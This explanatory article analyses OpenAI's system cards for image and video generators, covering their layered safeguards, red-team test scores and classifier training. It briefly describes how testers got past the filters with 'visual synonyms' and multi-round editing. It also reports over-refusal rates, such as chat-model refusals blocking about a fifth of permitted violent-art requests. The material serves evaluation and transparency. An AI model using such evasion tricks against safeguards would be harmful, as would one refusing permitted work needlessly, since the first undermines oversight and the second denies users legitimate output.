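# OpenAI's system cards for image and video generators, from DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT Images

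## What are these system cards, and which generators do they cover?

A system card is a document in which an AI developer describes the risks of a system it is releasing, the tests it ran for those risks and the safeguards it added. OpenAI publishes system cards for its language models and for its generators, which turn a written request (and in later versions an uploaded picture) into a new image or video. It published the first generator card, for DALL·E 3, in October 2023 and the most recent, for ChatGPT Images 2.6, in November 2026.

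OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people generate 4 billion images a week across ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the API, which outside developers use to build on OpenAI's models. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reported more than 3 billion. At 4 billion a week, a fault that spoils one image in a million produces 4,000 bad images every week, so small differences between the percentages in the cards matter more than they seem to.

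### Where the form came from

The system card descends from the model card, a short sheet that states what a machine-learning model is for, how its makers tested it and how well it works for different groups of people. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed that anyone releasing a model should attach one. In April 2022 OpenAI published a longer document on risks and limitations alongside the preview of DALL·E 2, an earlier image generator. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) links to that document under the label "System Card", and in a footnote the company credits both model cards and system cards as its inspiration.

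The change of name reflects a broader subject, since a model card describes one trained model, while a system card also describes what the company has built around it. For DALL·E 3, that included lists of banned words, filters that check the finished picture, and ChatGPT, which rewrites the user's request before the image model receives it. Outside testers used DALL·E 3 through both ChatGPT and the API, and OpenAI warned that results could differ because the two routes did not always have the same safeguards.

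OpenAI (2026) still uses the older form for single models. Its *CSAM Image Classifier Model Card*, published on 16 November, covers a model that detects child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and describes its training data, performance across demographic groups, intended uses and known limitations. Mitchell is among the writers who welcomed it. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) argue in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety and Transparency* that platforms had until then relied on a very small number of opaque classifiers to find new abuse images, with little evidence of how well they worked. The card is not part of the series below because the model does not generate images.

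### The documents and their dates

After DALL·E 3, OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) covered the company's first public video generator. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) added a new feature to the existing card for GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The generators that followed each got their own card: OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026). Images 2.6 launched on 4 November 2026, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* web page lists a card for it.

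| Date | Document | What the generator could newly do |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October 2023 | DALL·E 3 System Card | Make images from text, with ChatGPT writing the detailed prompt |
| 9 December 2024 | Sora System Card | Make videos of up to 20 seconds from text, images or other videos |
| 25 March 2025 | Addendum to GPT-4o System Card | Transform uploaded images; photorealism; readable text |
| 30 September 2025 | Sora 2 System Card | Add synchronised sound to video; more accurate physics |
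| 21 April 2026 | ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card | Search the web and reason before drawing; dense text |
| 8 September 2026 | ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card | Edit with fewer unwanted changes; work from sketches |
| November 2026 | ChatGPT Images 2.6 System Card | Make short animations (GIFs); edit more precisely |

The table has no row for Images 1.5, which seems to have been released without a system card of its own. OpenAI launched it on 16 December 2025 with a post, OpenAI's *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (2025), which covers editing, lettering, speed and price but has no safety section and doesn't mention a system card. Where the PDF edition of the Images 2.0 card, OpenAI's *System Card* (2026), compares the new model with its two predecessors, it links to the document on 4o image generation and to the December launch post. That Images 1.5 has no card is an inference from these links,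 not a statement by OpenAI. A missing card would leave a gap in the documentation, because OpenAI describes the safeguards of Images 2.0 as built on the same foundations as those of Images 1.5.

OpenAI has since discontinued Sora. TechInformed, a trade publication, reported that OpenAI removed the original version for users in the United States on 13 March 2026, while it was still adding features to Sora 2, including an editor on 19 March. On 24 March it announced the end of the whole product. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), Sora was using a lot of computing power when every leading AI company was short of it, and OpenAI wanted to concentrate its people and chips elsewhere. The website and app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the API's shutdown date. Axios gave commercial reasons for the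 closure, so it is poor evidence for or against the safeguards in the two Sora cards.

### How the generators make a picture

DALL·E 3 and Sora are diffusion models. To train one, engineers add random noise to real pictures in known amounts until only static remains, and teach the model to estimate the noise so that it can remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure static and removes a little noise at a time, so the whole picture sharpens together. The written prompt guides each step towards a picture that fits the words.

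OpenAI describes the same process for Sora, except that the static fills a whole video. The model works on many frames at once, which helps it keep a person looking the same after they walk behind a tree and reappear. The software first compresses the video and then cuts it into "spacetime patches", small blocks that each cover part of the frame for a short stretch of time. The model works on these patches rather than raw pixels, much as a language model works on tokens, which are fragments of words. OpenAI also wrote very detailed captions for Sora's training material, as it had for DALL·E 3, so that the model would follow instructions more closely.

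The DALL·E 3 system uses separate models for conversation and image generation. A user tells ChatGPT what they want, GPT-4 turns the request into a longer description, and DALL·E 3 generates an image from it. Even a request as short as "A portrait of a veterinarian" becomes a detailed description of a scene. Because only text passes between the two models, OpenAI could edit that text before it reached DALL·E 3, for instance by removing a public figure's name.

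The generator in GPT-4o, by contrast, is autoregressive, meaning that it produces its output one piece at a time, each depending on all the pieces before it, as language models do with text. An autoregressive image model represents a picture as a long sequence of tokens, predicts them in order, and then converts the finished sequence into pixels. OpenAI stresses that the generator is part of GPT-4o and can use all of that model's knowledge, which helps to explain why it is good at following long instructions and at lettering. This integration also makes safety harder. The conversation and any uploaded photographs can shape the picture directly, so a filter that reads one short prompt misses much more of what determines the picture than it did with DALL·E 3.

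### What each new ability added to the risk

To make DALL·E 3 depict a particular person, a user had to name or describe them, and a filter could look for the name. An uploaded photograph identifies its subject without words, and the subject may be a classmate or former partner who would not be on a list of celebrities. Editing in several rounds adds to the risk. Outside testers who attacked Sora for OpenAI fed their most worrying result back in as starting material and reached forbidden content that they could not get from a single prompt. They also found that harmless uploads could become erotic or violent videos, or deepfakes (realistic fakes of real people), unless OpenAI strengthened its filters. OpenAI restricted uploads of faces when it launched Sora. With Sora 2, it restricted all video uploads as well as images of photorealistic people. By Images 2.5, better editing was a main selling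 point, and OpenAI had added a check that considers the uploaded picture and the request together. This check is sensible because a holiday photograph and a request to change the clothes in it can each look innocent alone.

Realism matters because a convincing fake photograph of a politician is more likely to fool people than a cartoon is. OpenAI discusses realism as a source of risk in the cards for Sora 2, Images 2.0 and Images 2.5. In the last two, it warns in almost the same words that heightened realism could, without safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes of real people, places or events. OpenAI doesn't measure in either card how much more convincing the images have become.

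Early image generators tended to turn lettering into gibberish. A model that can write legibly is useful for posters and diagrams, but also for forged receipts, letters and screenshots. It can also put instructions into a picture, which connects the image cards to the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for testing models for severe harms and deciding what safeguards they need before release. The 2026 version tracks three categories of harm (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement), and a model that reaches the High level in any of them must have special safeguards. OpenAI tested whether Images 2.0 could produce images, such as infographics, that would help a novice make a dangerous substance. A bioweapons expert judged that a few of the results might help, and the company set its safeguards as if the model were High in biology.

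Sound arrived with Sora 2. A fake video could now copy a person's voice along with their face, and a clip could break the rules through its speech while every frame looked harmless. OpenAI therefore ran its filters over transcripts of the audio as well as over the frames. (A transcript records the words and not whose voice speaks them, so it is little use against imitation.)

Images 2.0 added a "thinking mode" that reasons about a request, searches the web and can make several images from one prompt. Someone could ask for a poster about that morning's news and get the right names and places without supplying them, which would be as useful to a propagandist as to a teacher. OpenAI names greater realism as the only new challenge for Images 2.0 and does not list search as a separate hazard, but it did test thinking mode separately from the standard mode. Images 2.6 can make GIFs, a limited return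 to moving images about six months after the Sora app closed.

### Precision and recall

Most of the safety figures in the cards are versions of two measures, recall and precision. Suppose testers collect 1,000 pictures, of which 100 break the rules. They run a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, to label each picture "violating" or "permitted". It flags 120 pictures as violating, and 90 of those do break the rules. Recall is the share of rule-breaking pictures that the classifier flagged, which is 90 out of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged pictures that break the rules, which is 90 out of 120, or 75%.

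Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. If OpenAI lowers the classifier's threshold for blocking, it will catch some of the 10 pictures it missed but also block more than the 30 harmless ones it blocked before.

Precision depends on how common violations are. In the example, the classifier wrongly flagged 30 of 900 innocent pictures, or one in 30. If it checked a million pictures of which only 1,000 broke the rules, it would still catch 900 of them, so recall would stay at 90%. But it would also flag 33,300 innocent pictures, and precision would drop from 75% to under 3%. This matters for reading the cards because OpenAI often tests with prompts that it wrote or collected to cause trouble. OpenAI cautions that the figures for Images 2.0 do not measure how often such prompts turn up in ordinary use.

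The labels also change from card to card. For its nudity tests on Sora, OpenAI reports "accuracy", but the formula printed beneath it is for recall, the share of violating samples that the checks stopped. For Sora 2, OpenAI calls recall "not_unsafe" and pairs it with "not_overrefuse", which measures how well the checks avoid blocking permitted content. This second score is different from precision, though the two are easy to confuse. In the first example above, 870 of the 900 innocent pictures got through, so the classifier would score 96.7% on not_overrefuse even though its precision was 75%.

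## How do the safeguards in the cards work, and what do their overall scores mean?

OpenAI surrounds each generator with a safety stack, meaning all the layers that can refuse, alter or block a request, or withhold the finished output, before the user sees anything. Most of the overall scores in the cards measure the generator and its stack together, so a generator that draws almost anything on request can still score well if the layers block enough harmful requests and outputs.

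### One request, layer by layer

Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a local councillor to ChatGPT and asks for a realistic picture of police arresting him. The picture could become a satirical poster or a smear, and no single word in the request is suspicious.

The chat model handles the request first. OpenAI calls it the "first line of defense" for 4o image generation, the generator built into GPT-4o, because its general safety training can lead it to decline a request before the image tool starts.

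If the chat model goes ahead, filters check the text. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI ran classifiers such as its Moderation API, a general-purpose text filter, on the messages between the user and ChatGPT. It also kept blocklists of forbidden terms, compiled from its work on DALL·E 2, its own search for risks and the experience of early users. A blocklist is fast and predictable, but it only works if the user types a listed word. Testers got past the text filters of early versions with what OpenAI calls visual synonyms, which are harmless words for something that looks like the forbidden thing. OpenAI took this as evidence that input classifiers are not enough on their own.

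With DALL·E 3, ChatGPT then rewrote the prompt. Besides removing public figures' names, OpenAI used this step to make branded objects generic and fill in missing details about people. Rewriting has an advantage over blocking, since the user still gets a picture, but it may not be the picture they asked for. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes or gave human features to things that weren't human. Better rewriting also takes longer. OpenAI tried passing ChatGPT's prompt through a further language model, and the best combination scored 77.1 on an internal test of how well the rewritten prompts followed its guidelines. The version it launched scored 64.0, because OpenAI decided that the improvement was not worth the extra delay and complexity. (The scores mean something only relative to each other.)

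The councillor's photograph needs a separate check. In the 4o system, image classifiers examine uploads, and some look specifically for abuse material and for children, but none of those would flag an ordinary portrait of an adult. The joint analysis of upload and request that OpenAI added with Images 2.5 is more likely to catch misuse of such a photograph.

The last check examines the generated image, and it is the only one that works on what the user would receive. During an early trial of DALL·E 3, the model occasionally drew public figures whom nobody had named. No text filter could have caught that, so OpenAI added an output classifier for public figures. When the output classifier for sexual images detected a problem, the system could resubmit the prompt with a flag that steered the diffusion process away from whatever had triggered the classifier. Diffusion suits this method because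 it builds an image in small steps, and the classifier can slightly adjust each one.

Some safeguards operate outside this sequence. OpenAI filters the training data before training a generator, and it reviews activity after users receive their images. In the Images 2.0 card, OpenAI reports that it has broadened its monitoring during and after use, and that it sometimes suspends an account when it finds a continuing pattern of biological misuse.

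### From word lists to a reasoning monitor

The order of the checks has changed little since 2023. What OpenAI uses to make them has changed a lot.

| Stage | DALL·E 3 | 4o image generation | Images 2.0 | Images 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the image tool starts | ChatGPT refusals, text classifiers | Chat model refusals | Safety classifiers | Policy checks by a language model |
| Input to the generator | Blocklists, rewritten prompts | Text and image classifiers | Safety reasoning monitor | Safety reasoning monitor, plus joint analysis of prompt and picture |
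| Finished picture | Image classifiers | CSAM classifiers, safety reasoning monitor | Safety reasoning monitor | Safety reasoning monitor |

The largest change is the safety reasoning monitor, a model that takes in both text and images and that OpenAI trained specifically to reason about content policies. An ordinary classifier learns to recognise one sort of thing, such as nudity or a particular symbol, but many of OpenAI's rules for 4o image generation also depend on context, which is harder to judge. For example, users may generate hateful symbols in a critical or educational context, as long as the picture doesn't clearly praise an extremist cause. They may also generate violence in fiction and art, but OpenAI tries to prevent photorealistic gore in certain contexts.

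In March 2025 the monitor examined only finished pictures. By April 2026, OpenAI was also using it to check all the text and images given to the generator. For Images 2.5, OpenAI replaced the first-stage classifiers with checks by a language model. It described the monitor as trained to reason about a prompt's intent as well as about policy.

The safeguards OpenAI lists for 4o image generation and its successors don't include blocklists or prompt rewriting, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it dropped them. Both made more sense when the generator received only a short text.

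Replacing word lists with language models also has a drawback. A word list and an image classifier fail for unrelated reasons, so one may well catch what the other misses, but two language models from the same company may misjudge the same borderline request in the same way. The test results for Images 2.0 provide a rough check on how much this happens.

### The scores for 4o image generation

OpenAI tested the 4o stack on prompts from three sources. Outside red teamers (testers who try to make a system produce what it should not) held thousands of hostile conversations with it, and OpenAI turned these into an automatic test. OpenAI also had a model write thousands more conversations, with and without uploaded images, to test each part of the policy. The remaining prompts were text-only and meant to resemble real use.

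OpenAI ran each test set twice, once with only the filters on prompts and pictures, and once with the chat model's refusals as well. Higher scores are better for both not_unsafe (forbidden output prevented) and not_overrefuse (permitted requests fulfilled).

| Test prompts | Safeguards | not_unsafe | not_overrefuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human red teaming | Filters only | 0.955 | 0.941 |
| Human red teaming | Filters and chat refusals | 0.971 | 0.856 |
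| Automated red teaming | Filters only | 0.969 | 0.899 |
| Automated red teaming | Filters and chat refusals | 0.975 | 0.830 |
| Realistic prompts | Filters only | 0.929 | 0.996 |
| Realistic prompts | Filters and chat refusals | 0.932 | 0.993 |

On the human set, chat refusals cut the rate of unsafe results by more than a third, from 4.5% to 2.9%, but raised the rate of needless refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%. OpenAI doesn't give the denominators, but if the first rate is a share of forbidden requests and the second a share of permitted ones, then 16 fewer of every 1,000 forbidden requests succeeded and 85 more of every 1,000 permitted ones failed. That tradeoff is easy to accept if the 16 are sexual images of real people and doubtful if they are slightly too bloody film posters, but the overall score counts both the same.

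The automated set shows the same tradeoff, but a less favorable one, with 6 fewer unsafe results per 1,000 and 69 more needless refusals. On realistic prompts, chat refusals barely changed either score. This suggests that the chat model mostly errs on borderline requests, which red teamers write far more often than ordinary users do.

Surprisingly, the realistic prompts have the lowest not_unsafe scores of the three sets, although one would expect people trying to break the system to succeed more often than people who aren't. OpenAI doesn't comment on this. It says it drew the examples from across its safety categories, so they aren't a representative sample of ordinary requests, and the mix of categories may be harder. Another possibility is that OpenAI adjusted the stack while tracking its scores on the red-teaming data, which would inflate those scores. In either case, it would be wrong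 to conclude that about 7% of everyday pictures from 4o broke the rules.

OpenAI takes the similar results on the human and automated sets as a reason for more confidence. This is partly justified, since 0.971 and 0.975 are close and humans tend to find tricks that a model wouldn't. But OpenAI applied the same policies to both sets, and it used an automatic grader for both when it broke the results down by subject. If the grader misses some kinds of violations, both scores will be too high.

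The chat model's refusals did the most damage in the category of violent, abusive or hateful imagery. On the 1,266 human-written examples in this category, they raised not_unsafe from 0.914 to 0.952 but lowered not_overrefuse from 0.917 to 0.795, so the system turned down about one permitted request in five. OpenAI had deliberately adopted a more permissive policy here than for DALL·E, while admitting that it is hard to tell bullying, for example, from self-deprecating humour. These scores suggest that the chat model's refusals partly reversed that change.

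The human set contained only 25 examples on instructions for illicit activities, and the reported not_unsafe score is 0.999. Pass-or-fail marks on 25 examples can't produce that number, because one failure would lower the score to 0.96. Perhaps the grader gives each pass slightly less than full marks. The not_overrefuse score of 0.959 fits that guess, since 24 passes at 0.999 and one zero average to 0.959. Even a perfect result on 25 examples would be weak evidence, because a system that failed one time in ten would still pass all 25 about 7% of the time. The automated set had 309 examples on the same subject, and its score with all safeguards on was a more believable 0.977.

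### What happened to 3,112 hostile prompts

For Images 2.0, OpenAI dropped these two scores and counted pictures instead. It wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden images across all its safety categories and ran them through the generator. A grading model then judged each picture ten times, with high reasoning effort, and OpenAI used the consensus. For every picture that broke the rules, OpenAI checked separately whether the prompt layer would have blocked the request and whether the image layer would have blocked the picture. Readers can therefore see how much the two layers overlap.

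| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Judged to break the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the image layer | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt layer | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught only by the prompt layer | 60 (8.8%) | 49 (10.6%) |
| Caught by either layer (combined recall) | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
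| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Safe output, as a share of all pictures | 99.1% | 99.2% |

In instant mode, the standard one, the image layer caught 598 of the 685 forbidden pictures. The prompt layer caught 60 of the remaining 87, and the other 27 would have reached the user.

The case for having several layers depends on their failing independently. The image layer missed 12.7% of the forbidden pictures and the prompt layer missed 22.8%. If these failures were independent, both layers would miss 12.7% of 22.8%, which is 2.9%, or about 20 pictures. They both missed 3.9%, or 27 pictures, so they tend to fail on the same cases, but only slightly. The prompt layer caught 78% of the pictures that the image layer also caught, and 69% of those that the image layer missed. In thinking mode, the expected and observed rates were closer, at 12.0% and 12.5%. This is mildly reassuring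 about language models checking each other's work, although it only covers violations that the grader, also a model, detected.

Both modes end up with about 99% safe output, although combined recall, the share of forbidden pictures that the filters catch, is much lower in thinking mode (87.5%) than in instant mode (96.1%). Thinking mode makes up for this by generating fewer forbidden pictures in the first place. The share of all prompts that get a forbidden picture past the filters is the share that generate one multiplied by the share of those that the filters miss. For instant mode that is 22.0% times 3.9%, or 0.87%, and for thinking mode it is 6.7% times 12.5%, or 0.84%.

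OpenAI attributes the smaller number of forbidden pictures to safe completions, a method it used to train the thinking model. When the model gets a bad request, it tries to produce a harmless version instead of refusing or complying. This probably also explains the lower recall, though OpenAI doesn't say so. If the model makes the blatant requests harmless itself, the remaining forbidden pictures come from requests whose problem is hard to spot, and the prompt layer caught fewer than half of those. The lower recall on these harder cases doesn't mean that the filters got worse.

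Instant mode depends more on the filters than thinking mode does. If every filter failed at once, about 22% of these prompts would produce a forbidden picture in instant mode, compared with fewer than 7% in thinking mode. OpenAI says the 22% does not indicate a weakness in instant mode's end-to-end safety, which is true as long as the filters are running.

The 99% figure is also easy to misread because OpenAI counts an output as safe if either the grader found nothing wrong with the picture or the stack caught it. In instant mode, 2,427 of the 3,112 pictures were harmless, and they count as successes even if the filters would have blocked them, so a stack that blocked every request would score 100%. OpenAI reports no equivalent of not_overrefuse for Images 2.0, so outsiders can't tell whether these safeguards refuse more or fewer permitted requests than the 4o ones did. This is the biggest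 gap in the newer scores, because most of the downside of extra safety in the 4o results showed up in that measure.

In thinking mode, the first run of 3,112 prompts produced so few forbidden pictures that OpenAI ran the same prompts again to measure recall better. Repeating a prompt provides less information than trying a new one. The total of 6,944 is not a multiple of 3,112, so either some prompts ran more often than others or some attempts produced no picture.

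### Images 2.5 and the McNemar test

Images 2.5 consists of two models, Sunburst and Flare. OpenAI tested both, along with Images 2.0, on a fixed set of hostile prompts and sorted each result into one of three outcomes.

| Model | Safe picture generated | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
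| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |

Sunburst showed a third fewer unsafe pictures than Images 2.0. OpenAI used the McNemar test, which compares two systems on the same prompts, to check whether such differences could be due to chance. The test counts only the prompts on which the two models had different outcomes. If the models are equally safe, each of these disagreements is equally likely to favour either one. With 20 disagreements, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would happen by chance about 4% of the time, which is under the usual 5% threshold for significance. A split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would happen about 12% of the time, so it wouldn't count as significant.

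None of the differences in unsafe pictures was statistically significant, either overall or in any policy category. OpenAI writes that the new models generally do as well as Images 2.0 or better, and that "minor regressions are not statistically significant". This is correct, but the improvements aren't significant either. The drop from 1.64% to 1.09% is encouraging but doesn't yet prove that Sunburst is safer.

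The measurable change was that both new models responded to hostile prompts with harmless images more often than Images 2.0 did, and the filters blocked correspondingly less. OpenAI marks 12 of 60 comparisons as significant, without correcting for the number of comparisons. Chance alone would produce about three. The 12 results amount to six shifts, each counted twice, because a prompt that moves into the "safe" column usually leaves the "blocked" one.

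Some of the categories are tiny. For extremism, the share of unsafe pictures fell from 2.56% for Images 2.0 to zero for its successors. Those percentages fit a set of just 39 prompts, which would mean a drop from one unsafe picture to none. For violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, the share rose from 2.45% to 2.86% for Sunburst and 3.27% for Flare, which fits six, seven and eight pictures out of 245. Differences this small are weak evidence that the safeguards got better or worse.

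The "blocked" column has the same weakness as the safe-output score. Its heading refers to unsafe generations that the stack blocked, but OpenAI defines it as cases where the stack blocked the prompt and showed no image. The column might therefore count needless blocks, even though it is labelled "higher is better".

### How far the scores can be compared

The Images 2.0 card reports that 0.87% of hostile prompts in instant mode ended in an unsafe picture. The Images 2.5 card, published five months later, reports 1.64% for Images 2.0, nearly twice as high. In the later card's side-by-side test, Sunburst had a lower rate than its predecessor, Images 2.0, at 1.09%. Comparing that figure with the 0.87% in the earlier card would wrongly suggest that Sunburst did worse.

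OpenAI doesn't explain the discrepancy. Images 2.0 produced forbidden pictures for 24.7% of prompts in the later test, up from 22.0%, but most of the overall increase comes from the filters, which missed 3.9% of forbidden pictures in the first test and 6.6% in the second, assuming every block in the second was justified. The prompts, the grader or the safeguards may have changed. OpenAI doesn't say how many prompts the later test used. The three overall rates are consistent with 34, 44 and 51 pictures out of 3,112, so it may have reused the earlier prompts, but they are also consistent with other totals.

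The 4o scores are even less comparable. The change from a not_unsafe score of 0.971 to 99.1% safe output does not show that OpenAI cut failures by two thirds in a year, because the first number comes from conversations by human red teamers and the second from prompts that OpenAI designed itself. OpenAI also changed what it counts as a failure. It used to check pictures against a list of forbidden categories, and it now judges the real risk of harm from the output, so the same picture might fail in 2025 and pass in 2026.

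The useful comparisons are therefore those within a single card, where OpenAI reran the old model on the new test. OpenAI says the Images 2.6 card of November 2026 also includes safety evaluations, but their results can show progress over Images 2.5 only if OpenAI tested both models in the same way.

More fundamentally, OpenAI writes the policy, the prompts and the grader as well as the safeguards, and an image counts as a miss only if the grader flags it as a violation. If the grader and the monitor both fail to detect a slur in a less common language, or a symbol that only one community would recognise, the image counts as safe and improves the score. Grading each image ten times reduces random errors but can't remove an error that the grader makes every time. OpenAI acknowledges in the Images 2.5 card that the automated labels may contain errors and that the findings apply only to that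 test set and those configurations. It doesn't report how often human reviewers agree with the grader, which would help show how much these errors matter.

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) tested seven models from several companies under one protocol, including the image generators Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 4.5. The protocol combined standard benchmarks, deliberate attacks, multilingual tests and compliance checks. The report argues that existing evaluations are fragmented because each covers only one medium or one type of threat, and it found that safety varied widely among the models. It included none of OpenAI's image generators, so its results can't be used to check the figures in the cards, but it does show that outside testers can apply the same tests to different companies' generators.

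Still, OpenAI has good reasons to test with a fixed set of hostile prompts. Violations are rare in ordinary use, so a random sample would mostly contain harmless requests. If one request in 10,000 led to a forbidden picture, a random sample of 3,112 would probably contain none, and OpenAI would learn nothing about its filters. Hostile prompts produced 685 forbidden pictures in instant mode. A fixed set also makes the test repeatable, which made the side-by-side results for Images 2.5 possible. Engineers can change one filter, run the same prompts again and see which pictures now get through, which they can't do with a new group of human testers each time.

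Hardly anyone writes prompts as difficult as the test prompts, so the failure rates are much too high for everyday use. Applying the 0.87% rate to the 4 billion images that people now make each week would give a meaningless figure of 35 million forbidden pictures. The rate may understate the risk from a determined abuser, though, because it applies to a single attempt. If each attempt were independent and had a 0.87% chance of success, someone who made 100 would have a 58% chance of getting at least one forbidden picture. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI may notice the pattern and suspend the account before the hundredth. The published scores don't account for repeated attempts or for this monitoring.

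## What do the cards report about sexual content?

OpenAI has published figures on sexual content since its first generator card, and the DALL·E 3 card still has the most detail on how the safeguards work. In 2023, OpenAI used the word "racy" for anything that could contain nudity or sexual content. The results below concern adults, because stricter rules apply to sexual content involving minors.

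### Filtering DALL·E 3's training data

Before training DALL·E 3, OpenAI removed the most explicit sexual and violent pictures from its data. It had used broad filters for this with DALL·E 2. For DALL·E 3 it loosened the broad filters and added narrower ones for the material it most wanted to keep out, such as graphic sexualisation. (OpenAI writes that it "lowered the threshold", which for many filters would mean removing more. But it also says that the change enlarged the training set, so the filters must have removed less.)

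Pictures of women made up a disproportionate share of what the sexual content filters removed. OpenAI suggests that public image collections may contain more sexualised pictures of women than of men, and that the filter itself may have learned to associate women with sexual content. Either way, the model has fewer pictures of women to learn from. For example, if a filter removes 100 of 500 pictures of women and 25 of 500 pictures of men, women make up 400 of the remaining 875 pictures, or 46%, and a model trained on those pictures will tend to draw fewer women.

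OpenAI doesn't report how much the looser filters helped. It found that DALL·E 3 tended by default to draw people who looked white, female and young. But when OpenAI tested the model again in 2025, with prompts such as "a doctor", 86% of the people in the pictures were male. The balance of men and women depends on the prompts, and neither result isolates the effect of the filters.

### Teaching a classifier to recognise sexual images

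Early versions of DALL·E 3 could still draw sexual images, so OpenAI built a classifier to check every finished picture. It combined a small new model with CLIP, an existing OpenAI model that had learned from captioned pictures to turn any image into a list of numbers describing its content. OpenAI left CLIP unchanged and trained only the small model, which converts the numbers into a safety score. This is much easier than training a whole classifier from scratch.

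The small model still needed pictures with correct labels. OpenAI first ran a text filter over users' prompts and gave each generated picture the same label as its prompt. This was easy but inaccurate. A prompt that looks sexual can produce a harmless picture, so the classifier was learning from some harmless pictures labeled "unsafe".

Checking every label by hand would have taken too long, so OpenAI used a Microsoft service that scores how likely a picture is to be racy. The service also gives a yes-or-no result, but OpenAI found those results unreliable and used only the scores. It ranked the pictures by score, checked a sample of 1,024 by hand to choose a cut-off, and used that cut-off to relabel the rest.

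Another problem was pictures that are harmless except for one small area. To train the classifier to detect these, OpenAI collected 100,000 sexual and 100,000 harmless images, then replaced a random region covering a fifth of each harmless image with a sexual image. A classifier trained only on these could have learned to detect the edges of the patch instead of its content. OpenAI therefore made a second copy of each picture with a harmless image pasted into the same place, so that the two copies differed only in the content of the patch.

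Finally, OpenAI changed the classifier to check three crops of each image, such as left, centre and right, and keep the highest score. It had previously checked only a centre crop, which leaves out the ends of a wide or tall image.

| Version of the classifier | Caught, of 64 hard images | Caught, early-trial images | False positives, separate test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 (1.6%) | 73.5% | 22.3% |
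| Original with three crops | 2 (3.1%) | 77.6% | 22.3% |
| Better training settings | 7 (10.9%) | 83.0% | 16.9% |
| Labels cleaned with Microsoft's scores | 24 (37.5%) | 89.8% | 9.6% |
| More cleaned data | 31 (48.4%) | 92.5% | 10.6% |
| Cut-and-paste images added | 41 (64.1%) | 92.5% | 10.4% |
| Cut-and-paste images and three crops | 50 (78.1%) | 93.9% | 10.4% |

Detection on the hard images rose from 1.6% to 64.1% with one crop, and from 3.1% to 78.1% with three crops.

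Cleaning the labels helped the classifier catch 17 more of the 64 images in the hard set. Adding the cut-and-paste images, which OpenAI singles out for their effect on that set, helped it catch 10 more. Cleaning the labels also accounts for most of the drop in false positives, while the cut-and-paste images barely changed the false positives and made no difference to detection on images from the early trial. If another developer could copy only one of these steps, cleaning the labels would be the better choice.

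Better labels also reduced false positives without causing the classifier to miss many more sexual images, which moving the threshold couldn't have done. On the test set used for false positives, the final classifier wrongly flagged fewer than half as many harmless images as the original, while catching 88.1% of sexual images compared with the original's 88.9%.

The original classifier caught only one of the 64 hard images, which suggests that OpenAI chose them because it had missed images like them. A set chosen that way exaggerates the gain on ordinary pictures, so the early-trial column, where detection rose from 73.5% to 93.9%, is probably a better guide than the headline figure. Using three crops may also add false positives that the test missed. Keeping the highest of three scores can only make the classifier flag more pictures, yet the false-positive rate didn't change, possibly because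 the pictures in that test set were square. If so, OpenAI didn't measure the extra false positives on wide and tall pictures.

### Sexualised pictures that nobody asked for

Some harmless prompts led early versions of DALL·E 3 to draw suggestive pictures. OpenAI's examples include prompts for an individual enjoying a picnic in a park and for two men chasing a woman as she runs away. OpenAI saw this with both sexes, but particularly with women, and it cites research showing that such imagery harms the wellbeing of women and girls.

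Prompt filters can't catch sexual content that DALL·E 3 produces from a harmless prompt, such as a request for a picnic. Blocking the finished image would work, but the user would get an error message. OpenAI's solution was to run the prompt again and steer the model away from whatever had triggered the classifier.

OpenAI based the steering on a technique called classifier guidance. Each time the model removes some noise, the system also works out which small change to the half-finished picture would most reduce the classifier's score, and adds some of that change. In its standard form:

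new step = usual step + w × (change that most reduces the sexual-content score)

The number w sets how strongly the classifier steers the model. At zero, the model generates images as usual, but if w is too high, the model may distort the picture to satisfy the classifier. OpenAI said it would keep adjusting its thresholds to control sexualised output without losing quality.

On prompts designed to provoke unsolicited sexual images, the launch version of DALL·E 3 produced them 0.7% of the time. OpenAI says the rate "dropped" to this level but doesn't say from what, or how many prompts it used, so the size of the improvement is unknown. It's also unclear what judged the pictures. OpenAI's tests for DALL·E 3 relied on output classifiers, and if the classifier used to steer the model also judged the results, the 0.7% would mostly show that steering reduced the number of pictures that classifier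 flagged. Any sexual picture it failed to recognise would not trigger a second attempt and would also count as a success. OpenAI prints before-and-after pictures for several prompts, which readers can judge for themselves, but OpenAI chose which ones to print.

Classifier guidance depends on the small steps a diffusion model takes to produce an image, so it doesn't carry over directly to GPT-4o's autoregressive image generator. OpenAI doesn't list classifier guidance among the safeguards for 4o image generation or the later image models.

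### Sora: a difference of less than one sample

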